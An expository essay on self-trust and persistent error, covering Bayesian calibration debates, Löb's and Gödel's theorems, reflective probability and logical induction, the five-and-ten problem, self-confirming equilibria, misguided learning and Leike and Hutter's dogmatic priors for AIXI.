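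The statistician Joseph Kadane defended the theorem in a comment on Dawid's paper. He said that coherence is a mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be proved wrong. Kadane also pointed out that a fully coherent forecaster would have decided in advance how to respond to every observation and every future discovery in meteorology, and so would have no reason to change his mind now. Kadane is right that nobody can make such a plan, but that also means that no actual forecaster is justified in having the certainty that the theorem describes.

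Dawid wondered whether some coherent set of beliefs could track its own calibration well enough never to become miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) showed that none could. For example, any fixed method of forecasting will fail if it rains whenever the method gives rain a chance below 50% and stays dry whenever it gives rain a chance of 50% or more.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013) made a stronger version of Dawid's complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), which argues that the laws of probability require a kind of pride. He imagines someone who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. She succeeds if her credence that it is periodic eventually stays at 50% or higher when it is, and eventually stays below 50% when it isn't. A standard theorem implies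 that she must give probability 1 to succeeding.

Belot explains how to make her fail if she is open-minded, in the sense that no finite string of digits settles the question for her permanently. Some continuation will always raise her credence to at least 50%, and another will always lower it below 50%. If the sequence alternates between the two, she will keep changing her mind forever. If she is less open-minded and makes up her mind for good after, say, a million digits, she will be wrong about some sequences, because both periodic and non-periodic sequences begin with those digits.

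Belot also proves that the sequences that defeat an open-minded person are typical, in a sense mathematicians use for infinite spaces. A set of sequences is typical if, when two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, the second player can always make the finished sequence belong to the set. Yet she gives the sequences that defeat her probability zero. Belot objects that she isn't allowed to think, "This is the best method I have, but it might let me down," though he doesn't blame her for failing, because every method fails on this problem. She is also as confident here as she would be about estimating the bias of a coin, a far easier task.

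Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the argument depends on an optional rule called countable additivity. The rule says that if mutually exclusive possibilities can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without the rule, someone could assign probability 1 to some whole number having been chosen and probability zero to each particular number.

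Giving up the rule makes humility possible. Suppose a woman is 50% confident that a sequence comes from endless tosses of a fair coin. She gives the other 50% to the hypothesis that the tosses stop at some point and only 1s follow, but she gives probability zero to their stopping by any particular toss. Any digits she sees are equally likely on both hypotheses, so she knows in advance that her credence will stay at 50% forever.

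That is coherent by Elga's standard, though it is odd to be sure, for any date you can name, that an event will not happen by then, while thinking it may well happen eventually. *Deceptive Credences* (2020), which examines Elga's reply, describes cases worse than staying undecided, in which a person's credence approaches certainty in a falsehood and she can't tell this apart from becoming certain of a truth.

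In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger (2015) keeps countable additivity but questions the infinite sequences, observing that people only ever see finitely many digits. If a person gives every finite string positive probability, each string she might see begins both some sequences on which she would succeed and some on which she would fail, so she could not tell from any observation which kind she faces. Huttegger then uses a framework, due to Andrey Kolmogorov, in which two events count as the same when they differ only by something of probability zero. The sequences on which she fails disappear in that framework.

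Huttegger also denies that people should give a set of sequences positive probability just because it is typical in Belot's sense. Coin tosses support his view, because the set of sequences in which the proportion of heads never settles down is typical in that sense (the second player can keep pushing the proportion up and down), but nobody expects a fair coin to produce such a sequence. The appeal to Kolmogorov is less convincing as a defence against the charge of arrogance, because the person's own credences determine what has probability zero. The appeal also doesn't help the forecaster who has seen rain on alternate days, since his problem shows up in a finite record.

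A humble person might doubt that data can show whether any universal law of nature exists, or that people can identify the true law if there is one. *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference* (Pomatto and Sandroni, 2017) separates these doubts, gives conditions on credences that correspond to each, and relates those conditions to countable additivity. This makes the dispute more precise, since a person could have one doubt without the other.

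Belot's example is also unusually hard. According to *Pride and Probability*, a later response, success is typical for several natural classes of problems, though every sufficiently complex class contains some problems for which it isn't. Belot's objection is therefore strongest for complicated questions about the infinite future. Elga's reply shows that people can be humble without breaking the remaining laws of probability. But those laws don't require humility, so a coherent person may still be certain of success and be wrong.

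### What a coherent person can learn about her own errors

A reasoner can be immodest and still know that her credences are poor. If Ann had no idea whether the painting was genuine and settled on 0.5, she would expect a Brier penalty of 0.25, the highest anyone can expect for their own credence. But she would expect an even higher penalty for any other credence.

Ann can also believe that someone else is more accurate. Horowitz points out that immodesty only rules out expecting a specific alternative credence, given as a number, to be more accurate than one's own. One can still think that an omniscient god's credences are better, so long as one doesn't know what they are. Suppose that a conservator has X-rayed the painting. Ann fully trusts his judgment, and thinks there is a 2/3 chance that his credence is 0.95 and a 1/3 chance that it is 0.2. Her own credence is 0.7 because that is the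 average of the two, weighted by their chances. She expects a penalty of 0.21 for herself and only 0.085 for him, so she has an excellent reason to consult him even though she is immodest. She can't think that 0.2 is a better credence than hers while keeping hers, but if she learns that his is 0.2, she should adopt it immediately.

Horowitz also finds that immodesty depends on how many opinions a person has. She measures the accuracy of credences by the guesses they support when a person must choose between two claims. If Tim is 80% confident of rain, Jim is 60% confident, and neither has any other opinions, both will choose "rain" over "no rain", so Tim has no reason to think his credence is better than Jim's. Suppose both are also 70% confident that one of the first seven tickets will win a ten-ticket lottery. If they must choose between rain and those tickets, Tim will pick rain and Jim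 will pick the tickets, so each will prefer his own credence. Only someone with opinions at every level of confidence will prefer her exact credence to all others.

Whether coherent people expect to be calibrated also depends on when they learn how they have done. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed this and other conditions. People who know all previous outcomes always expect to be calibrated, but those who don't may not. Suppose a student answers 200 quiz questions and is 90% confident of each answer. A teacher marks the first hundred, and only 60 are right. If the student had allowed for the possibility that she was overconfident, she can coherently lower her confidence in the other hundred. If she had treated the questions as completely independent, she would learn nothing about the rest from the bad result.

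The forecaster who missed the alternating rain was in the second position. If he had begun with a credence of 1% that wet and dry days strictly alternate, ten days of alternation would have raised it to about 93%. But Belot shows that someone who adjusts her starting credences to handle sequences she would have failed on will then fail on others. And if a colleague points out the alternating pattern after 1,000 days, the forecaster can't coherently come to believe that it will last forever, because he gave that a probability of zero and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero. He would have to replace his starting assumptions, and the laws of probability don't specify when to do that.

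## Can a formal system vouch for its own soundness?

A coherent person must expect her own credences to be the most accurate, whatever they are, but the rule is almost the reverse for formal systems of mathematics. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. If it contains ordinary arithmetic, it can prove that it is free of contradictions only if it actually has a contradiction.

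The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. These axioms are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that "PA proves A" becomes the arithmetical statement that some number is the code of a proof of A. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □A. They write ⊢ A when the system actually proves A, and ⊥ for an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1.

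A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1 (written ⊥), so ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of 0 = 1", expresses consistency. Soundness is stronger, since a sound system proves only truths. No single sentence of PA can express it, because arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth, a result that logicians usually credit to Alfred Tarski. The nearest substitute is a separate statement □A → A for each sentence A, meaning "if the system proves A, then A".

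Let T be any system whose axioms a computer could recognise and which has enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns consistency, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 concerns soundness:

Gödel: if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Löb: if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

So T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when T already proves A. For example, Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at 0. It is true, but PA can't prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA can't even prove that *if* it proves Goodstein's theorem, then the theorem is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that this is surprising because everything PA proves is true.

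### How Löb's proof works

The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* introduces the proof with a similar joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that S is true. Then both S and its if-clause are true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

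Löb replaced "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express. He needed three facts about provability in T:

- If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When T proves something, it can also prove that it does, by checking the proof.
- T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). T can prove that joining a proof of "if A, then B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- T ⊢ □A → □□A. T can prove the first fact about itself.

He also needed Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property. Now assume that T proves □A → A.

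| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □S → □(□S → A) | Line 1, first and second facts |
| 3 | □S → (□□S → □A) | Line 2, second fact |
| 4 | □S → □□S | Third fact |
| 5 | □S → □A | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 7 | □S → A | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | S | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □S | Line 8, first fact |
| 10 | A | Lines 7 and 9 |

Every system of this kind can prove the first five lines. The assumption of trust is first used at line 6, and by line 10 T has proved A, although nothing in the argument was evidence for A.

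Gödel's theorem follows if we replace A with ⊥, the statement 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ then means that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 ≠ 1, this is equivalent to saying that T does not prove 0 = 1. But if T proves □⊥ → ⊥, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

### Self-approval as a symptom

A consistent system of this strength never proves its own consistency, while an inconsistent one always does, because it proves everything. Finding such a proof is therefore conclusive evidence that the system is inconsistent. Not having found one is harder to use as evidence, because even if someone has derived a million theorems without reaching ¬□⊥, the statement that the system is consistent, the next theorem still might be it.

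*The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that even if Gödel's second incompleteness theorem were false, a system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless, since an inconsistent system can also prove its own consistency. The theorem mattered mainly because it undermined David Hilbert's plan to justify powerful theories using weaker, safer ones. If a theory can't prove its own consistency, a weaker theory can't prove it either.

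People can have good reasons to think that PA is consistent despite Gödel's theorem. Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency in 1936 with a form of induction that goes beyond PA. We can also add ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom. The resulting system proves that PA is consistent but doesn't prove its own consistency. We can then add a consistency axiom for that system, and so on. None of this will reassure someone who doubts PA, because the stronger system includes everything she doubted.

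The theorem also depends on how we define a proof. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser introduced a definition under which a proof of A counts only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code number. In a consistent system, the same sentences are provable under this definition as under the usual one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the system can now prove its own "consistency". It has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, and it can check one by one that none of the finitely many smaller codes belongs to a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code doesn't count. Similarly, Roxanne's way of scoring her fuel gauge could never record a failure.

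The theorem doesn't apply to some very weak systems. The logician Dan Willard has studied such systems for decades, and his *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) describes how much arithmetic they can contain. Some of them can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product, so they can't prove the diagonal lemma. They can prove their own consistency if "proof" means a semantic tableau, a method that breaks a sentence into its parts and doesn't allow the use of previously proved results. If "proof" means the ordinary kind, even a natural system that proves only that every number has a successor is too strong to prove its own consistency.

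In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard describes these systems as having an axiom that states their own consistency, rather than deriving it from their other axioms. Adding such an axiom to PA, so that it covers the enlarged system as well, would produce a contradiction. Willard showed that adding one to weak systems does not, and he had to prove this from outside those systems because the axiom's presence is no evidence that it is true.

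### A consistent system that is wrong about itself

A system can also wrongly prove itself inconsistent. Let PA+ be PA with the added axiom □⊥, the claim that PA proves 0 = 1. PA+ proves its own inconsistency, but it is consistent if PA is. If adding □⊥ led to a contradiction, PA could prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

PA+ therefore proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, that the number does not code such a proof. Logicians call this combination ω-inconsistency. It isn't an ordinary contradiction, because a proof has finitely many steps and can't rule out all the numbers one at a time.

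Since PA+ includes all the axioms of PA, it also proves that PA+ is inconsistent, which is false. But PA+ is unsound, because its extra axiom is false. It correctly implies that some of its theorems are false, but wrongly implies that 0 = 1 is one of them. Deriving more theorems will never reveal this mistake, since they are all compatible with it. The error is as stable as that of the forecaster who ruled out alternating weather from the start.

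### What changes when probabilities replace proofs

The limit on self-trust matters in practice for anyone who wants to build a self-improving machine. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky explains that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. A program that had to prove its successor's reasoning sound would therefore have to give each successor a weaker system than its own.

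In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way around part of the problem, and their sponsor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). A consistent system of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, but they showed that its language can refer to the system's own probabilities.

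Suppose that P assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. Ideally, P would assign probability 1 to every true statement about its own values and to no false ones. The sentence G, "P assigns G a probability below 1", makes this impossible. If P(G) is below 1, then G is true, so P(G) must be 1. If P(G) is 1, then G is false, so P(G) must be below 1.

The four authors asked for slightly less. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

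if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This requires certainty only about open ranges that contain the actual value. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P assigned the sentence 29%, it would have to assign 100% to that figure being below 30%, and therefore 100% to the sentence. If P assigned it 31%, it would have to assign the sentence 0%. The only value left is exactly 30%. P then assigns 100% to the sentence's probability being between 29.99% and 30.01%, but 30% to it being slightly below 30% and 70% to it not being below 30%.

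*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that such a P exists. The proof considers all coherent probability assignments that give probability 1 to some base theory, such as PA, and matches each one with the set of assignments that describe it correctly, in the sense of the rule above. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends the theorem about continuous functions on an interval to functions whose values are sets. It implies that at least one assignment belongs to its own set and therefore describes itself correctly.

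The argument needs the base theory to be consistent, so that at least one assignment exists to start with, but the theory doesn't have to be true. PA+ would work as well as PA. The resulting P would assign probability 1 to the false statement that PA is inconsistent, and probability 1 to the claim that P's own probability for that statement is above 99.99%. The reflection principle guarantees that P has accurate information about its own probabilities, but P can still assign high probability to false statements.

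Some errors about P itself also remain. P gives a probability of exactly 1 to G, the sentence that caused the trouble, and therefore also to the false claim that G's probability is below 1. The error is infinitely small, and Christiano said in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that he was happy to accept it, since programmers never rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, by Catherine Campbell-Moore, instead states such principles using a truth predicate, but some sentences then have only a range of probabilities.

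A more serious limitation is that P obeys the reflection principle but can't endorse it. Each instance has probability 1, but Christiano reported that the general statement has probability 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that P can't assign positive probability to the claim that P is coherent and obeys a version of the principle. The researchers had hoped to start from a small probability and raise it by repeated conditioning, which this result rules out. The existence proof also gives no method for finding P, and no computer program could calculate it, because P must assign probability 1 to every theorem of the base theory.

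### Logical induction

Mathematicians are uncertain about statements they may later prove, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent person must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

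Their alternative, logical induction, treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner will buy or sell shares each day at a price equal to its credence. Meanwhile a theorem prover gradually works through the consequences of a set of axioms. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

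Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for digits too far out to compute in time. A trader could sell it a share in each of 1,000 such digits, collect $200 and expect to pay out about $100. To stop losing money, the reasoner must lower its price to about 10 cents. If the price of a sentence kept swinging forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so prices must settle. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover, though the general construction is far from practical.

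A logical inductor can think its own axioms are probably consistent without being certain. If it works from Peano arithmetic (PA), its credence that PA is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor disproves its own consistency. That value could be 0.99, even though Gödel's theorem rules out a proof within PA.

The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), proves a form of self-trust. Let P_n be the reasoner's credences on day n and P_m its credences on some later day m. Roughly, when n is large,

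P_n(φ | P_m(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95.

If the reasoner assumes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a sentence, then under that assumption it is at least about 95% confident of the sentence now, even if it otherwise thinks the sentence unlikely. The idea is that a trader could exploit a persistent gap by buying at today's low price and selling later at the higher one.

The guarantee has an exception for paradoxes. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner's credence in it on day m is below 0.5. Given that this later credence is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so today's credence in it is very low, and the reasoner does not defer to its later self. Given only that the later credence is extremely close to 0.5, today's credence is about 0.5. As in the 2013 proposal, self-trust holds because it doesn't require infinite precision.

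A reasoner can easily have this kind of self-trust without reasoning well. If it gives a false sentence a credence of 0.97, never changes its mind and knows that it never will, it satisfies the formula perfectly. A logical inductor is better because it is under pressure from traders, whose profits depend on theorems that the prover finds without using the inductor's prices, so its guesses about what follows from the axioms are checked from outside.

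Logical induction does not independently check the axioms it starts from. A logical inductor that works from PA+ will become ever more confident that PA is inconsistent, and any trader who bets against it will lose money, because the theorem prover settles the bets. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If someone replaced the prices for the first million days with nonsense, the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor, since a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the reasoner's credences on any particular day are trustworthy.

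### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also cause a program to make a bad choice for a reason that is true. A program may take either a $5 note or a $10 note from a table. It knows its own code and chooses by searching for proofs about what would happen. Write "act" for what it takes and "pay" for what it receives, and let C be the sentence

(act = 5 → pay = 5) and (act = 10 → pay = 0).

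The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of C. This seems sensible because C appears to say that the $10 note is worthless. Suppose C is provable. The program will find the proof, take the $5 and receive $5, so the first half of C is true. The second half is also true because the program will not take the $10, and in formal logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. The proof system can derive these steps from the program's code, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem it then proves C, and the program takes the $5.

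The program has not proved anything false. Once it has taken the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is vacuously true, and so is "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars". The program's mistake was to treat such a statement as information about what the $10 note would have been worth. Its reason for taking the $5 is true because it took the $5, and people can fall into the same pattern without using formal logic.

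A critic in the online discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such a program isn't comparing its options, because it was written to look for one odd sentence and can only take the $5 or search forever. This fairly describes the simplest version. But a program that looks for proofs in favour of either note can have the same trouble if it happens to reach the bad proof first, so the order of its search may determine how much money it gets.

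Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a program choosing between a safe option that pays $5 and a risky one that pays $10 unless a certain self-referential sentence is true. The reflection principle fixes the sentence's probability at 10%, so the risky option should be worth $9 on average. But the principle doesn't restrict probabilities conditional on an action the program is certain not to take. The program can therefore assign the sentence a probability above 50%, conditional on taking the risky option. That option then looks worth less than $5, and the program never takes it.

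One proposed repair is the "chicken rule", which another contributor to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* mentions. Before comparing its options, the program checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action. For example, if it proves that it will take the $5, it must take the $10. To show that a proof of C would lead to taking the $5, the system would now have to rule out an earlier proof that triggers the rule. By Löb's theorem, it can't have the kind of trust in its own proofs that this requires, so the argument for C breaks down. The drawback is that the program must be unable to predict its own choice. If faulty axioms let it prove that it would never burn the money, it would burn the money.

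A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a second repair, which leaves the program's code out of the proof system's axioms. The system then can't prove what the program would do after finding a proof of C, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. But this also separates the program's decisions from the rest of the world, so the program can't reason properly about a rival who has read its code.

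The same commenter prefers that the program look for provable minimum payments and choose the action with the highest one. A proof that the $10 note pays at least $0 then does no harm, because there is also a proof that it pays at least $10. But in general, finding the highest provable minimum requires searching infinitely many proofs, which no program can finish.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests that the program should compare two modified copies of itself, one that always takes the $5 and one that always takes the $10. The second copy does take the $10, so no statement about its payment is vacuous, and the program can determine that this copy ends up with more money. This works well when the payment depends only on which note the program takes. If someone pays programs according to how they make decisions, a copy that simply takes a note is a different kind of program, and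 its earnings may not reliably predict what the original would get.

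## How can acting on a false belief produce evidence for it?

A weather forecaster sees whether it rained even if he gave rain no chance, but an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done. Her beliefs determine whom she hires and therefore what she can learn, so a false belief can keep her from seeing the evidence against it.

Suppose a manager thinks that 30% of the applicants from a certain college would succeed in a job, when in fact 60% would. A successful hire earns her company $10,000 and an unsuccessful one costs it $10,000, so she hires only from groups that she thinks have a success rate above 50%. She therefore turns down everyone from this college, so her estimate stays at 30% however long she works there.

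If she hired ten of them as a trial, she would expect three to succeed, but on average six would. Six or more successes would happen less than 5% of the time if her estimate were right, so that result would give her a reason to doubt it. Whether she changed her policy would depend on how firmly she held the estimate. If she held it as firmly as if she had already seen three successes in ten hires, six successes in the trial would raise it to 9 out of 20, or 45%, and she would still turn the college down. At the true rate, she would need more than twenty trial hires to raise her estimate above 50%.

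She is unlikely to run the trial, because she estimates that ten hires would lose the company $40,000. They would actually earn it $20,000 on average.

### Equilibrium with false beliefs

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) gave a general definition that covers such cases. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each person's strategy is the best response to what she believes the others will do, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens while they all follow their strategies. Her beliefs about what would happen otherwise can be wrong. For example, an employee might never ask for a raise because she thinks her boss would fire her, when he would actually agree. She can go years without seeing anything that contradicts her belief. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, her strategy would have to be the best response to what her boss would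 really do, so she would ask.

Long experience doesn't necessarily correct false beliefs. The lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)* point out that impatient players experiment little, so they may play a game many times and still not reach a Nash equilibrium.

The manager and the employee could both accept the truth if they saw it. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study people who can't, because the truth is not among the possibilities they consider. Each person has a set of models, and each model gives the probability of every outcome after every action. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, her strategy is the best one given her belief, and she is certain that the truth lies among the models in her set that come closest to it. Leaving aside private information, the distance of a model θ from the truth is

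K(θ) = Σₓ σ(x) × E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))]

where σ(x) is how often she takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, Q_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives it, and E is an average over the outcomes that really occur.

For example, a second manager hires freely from the college but is sure that its success rate is either 30% or 80%. The distance from the true rate of 60% is 0.19 for the 30% model and 0.10 for the 80% model. If 60 of her first 100 hires succeed, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by about 6,200. She becomes almost certain of a false figure. Further hires will make her surer, because the theorem only compares the models she started with.

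The first manager never hires from the college, so σ(x) in the formula is 0 for that action. A model's errors about that action therefore add nothing to the model's distance from the truth.

Esponda and Pouzo apply their definition to a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. In the model, each performance is a matter of luck and feedback has no effect, so a student who has just done badly will usually do better next time, and one who has just done well will usually do worse. If the instructor praises everything above average and criticises everything below it, performance improves by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and falls by as much after praise. He thinks each performance builds on the last, so he attributes these changes to his feedback. He then starts to criticise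 some good performances too, and only his reluctance to lie keeps him from criticising all of them. He remains wrong even though, unlike the first manager, he has plenty of experience of both actions.

Some false beliefs lead to actions that undermine them. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can sell 34 units at $2 or 2 units at $10, but he underestimates how steeply demand falls as the price rises. When he charges $10, his sales lead him to expect more than 26 units at $2, so he cuts the price. When he charges $2, his sales lead him to expect 10 units at $10, which would bring in $100 instead of $68, so he raises it again. His only Berk-Nash equilibrium is to choose between the two prices at random, charging $2 with probability 35/36. Under fairly general assumptions, every game has a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If people's behaviour settles down, it settles on one, but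 it may never settle down.

### Overconfidence that gets worse with learning

A person can start with one false belief and acquire others by learning from experience. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, model someone who overrates his own ability and has to work out something else, such as how good his colleagues are.

Suppose Dana runs a project team. The team's output is her ability plus the team's ability, minus a penalty for managing it badly. The team works best when the independence she gives it, measured in points, matches its ability, and each point of difference lowers output by 0.8 points. (Heidhues and colleagues use a smooth penalty, but a linear one makes the arithmetic easier.) Her ability and the team's are both 10, so the most they can produce is 20. She starts with a correct view of the team's ability but is certain that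 her own is 11.

In the first round she gives the team 10 points of independence, expects an output of 21 and gets 20. She can't blame herself, so she lowers her estimate of the team to 9.44, the figure that explains an output of 20. She then mistakenly reduces the team's independence to match, and output falls to 19.56, below the 20.44 she expected. She concludes that the team is worse than she thought.

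| Round | Independence she gives | Output she expects | Output she gets | Her new estimate of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 20 | 9.44 |
| 2 | 9.44 | 20.44 | 19.56 | 8.95 |
| 3 | 8.95 | 19.95 | 19.16 | 8.51 |
| 10 | 6.73 | 17.73 | 17.39 | 6.54 |
| Long run | 5 | 16 | 16 | 5 |

*Each round lasts long enough for luck to average out and for the new results to outweigh the old ones.*

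She stops when she thinks the team's ability is 5, because output is then exactly what she expects. Her one-point error about herself has led to a five-point error about the team and lowered output by four points. If company rules had kept the team's independence at 10, her estimate would have stopped at 9.44 and output would have stayed at 20. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of cases, someone who starts at or near the best action ends up with a less accurate belief if he can act on what he learns than if he can't.

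Higher stakes make this worse, though one might expect them to make people learn more carefully. Each of Dana's mistakes lowers output further, and she blames the team for that too. If each point of mismatch lowered output by 0.5, she would settle on an estimate of 8. At 0.9, she would settle on 0, and output would fall to 11.

Underconfidence is much less harmful. If Dana thought her ability was 9, an output of 20 would be higher than she expected, and she would conclude that the team was better than 10. She would then give it too much independence, see output drop a little, and lower her estimate of the team. She would settle on an estimate of 10.56 and lose 0.44 points of output. In this version of the model, an underconfident person always loses less than the amount by which she underrates herself.

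To explain why Dana doesn't eventually question her own ability, Heidhues and colleagues cite psychologists' finding that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also show that Dana needn't start out certain of her ability. If she began with an open mind about it but consistently overestimated her share of the work, she could end up with the same two false beliefs. This bias is plausible, because when researchers ask married couples how much of the housework each of them does, the answers usually add up to more than 100%.

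Overconfidence can also be harmless. If Dana only had to choose how hard to work, and the right choice depended only on her and the team's combined ability, she would come to believe that her ability was 11 and the team's was 9. She would still choose correctly, because the total of 20 would be right.

The theory is better developed mathematically than it is supported by evidence. Heidhues and colleagues mention managers who respond to a subordinate's disappointing work by controlling him more closely, which damages his motivation and makes his work worse, but that pattern could have other explanations. A laboratory study, *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, gives more direct support. Its biased participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and letting them experiment and gather new information did not help and sometimes made things worse.

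### Competition from a better model

A consultant might tell Dana that she and the team are both 10s. With the team's independence at 5, the consultant's model predicts an output of 10 + 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 16, and Dana's model also predicts 11 + 5 = 16. As long as she keeps managing according to her own model, new results will never favour the consultant's.

Heidhues and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. Suppose Dana has settled on her final belief and goes back over an endless record to work out how much of each result was luck. The luck will have exactly the distribution she expected, even if she looks only at a set of dates she picked in advance. The early rounds do contain evidence against her belief, but their share of the record shrinks towards zero. A more sophisticated test might use how quickly her beliefs settled. Heidhues and colleagues could not determine whether she would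 pass such a test, and they doubt that many people would run one.

If Dana gave the team 10 points of independence again, her model would predict an output of 12 and the consultant's would predict 20. So a wrong model can fit the evidence about as well as the true one if people act on it and it correctly predicts the results, even if it is badly wrong about everything else.

So it matters who is in charge while people compare models. Heidhues and colleagues imagine two political parties that both expect too much of policy and have opposite theories of why its results disappoint. Whichever party governs keeps pushing policy further in its preferred direction, which makes the results worse. A voter unsure which theory is right will come to favour the opposition's, because it better explains the current failures. If the opposition wins, its first small changes help, but then it pushes policy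 too far in its own direction. Frequent changes of power limit the damage, though neither theory is true.

Trading in a market doesn't always lead people to the truth either. Heidhues and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley about traders who infer what others know from prices but ignore how other people's learning affects those prices. The true model is among those the traders consider, and they return to it after a small disturbance. But they may also return to a false model, or their beliefs may cycle.

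### Dogmatic priors

Dana never considered the true explanation, but a reasoner that considers every possibility can also stay wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this about AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, revises those probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its starting probabilities, or prior, depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

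If the agent only has to predict a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the choice of language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no similar limit holds once the agent acts.

They start with any computable policy π, however foolish, such as pressing the same button forever. Let ξ be an ordinary prior. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call this going to hell. The new prior is

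ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same things, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent's credence in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from any deviation, which is less than ε. It will therefore keep to π as long as it expects π to bring more than ε.

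With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it expects at most 0.0099 from trying anything else. If pressing the button brings 0.1 and another button would bring 0.9, it will keep pressing the first. This agent is wrong about what the other button would do and could find out by pressing it once. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the program proved something true but irrelevant about the note it left behind.

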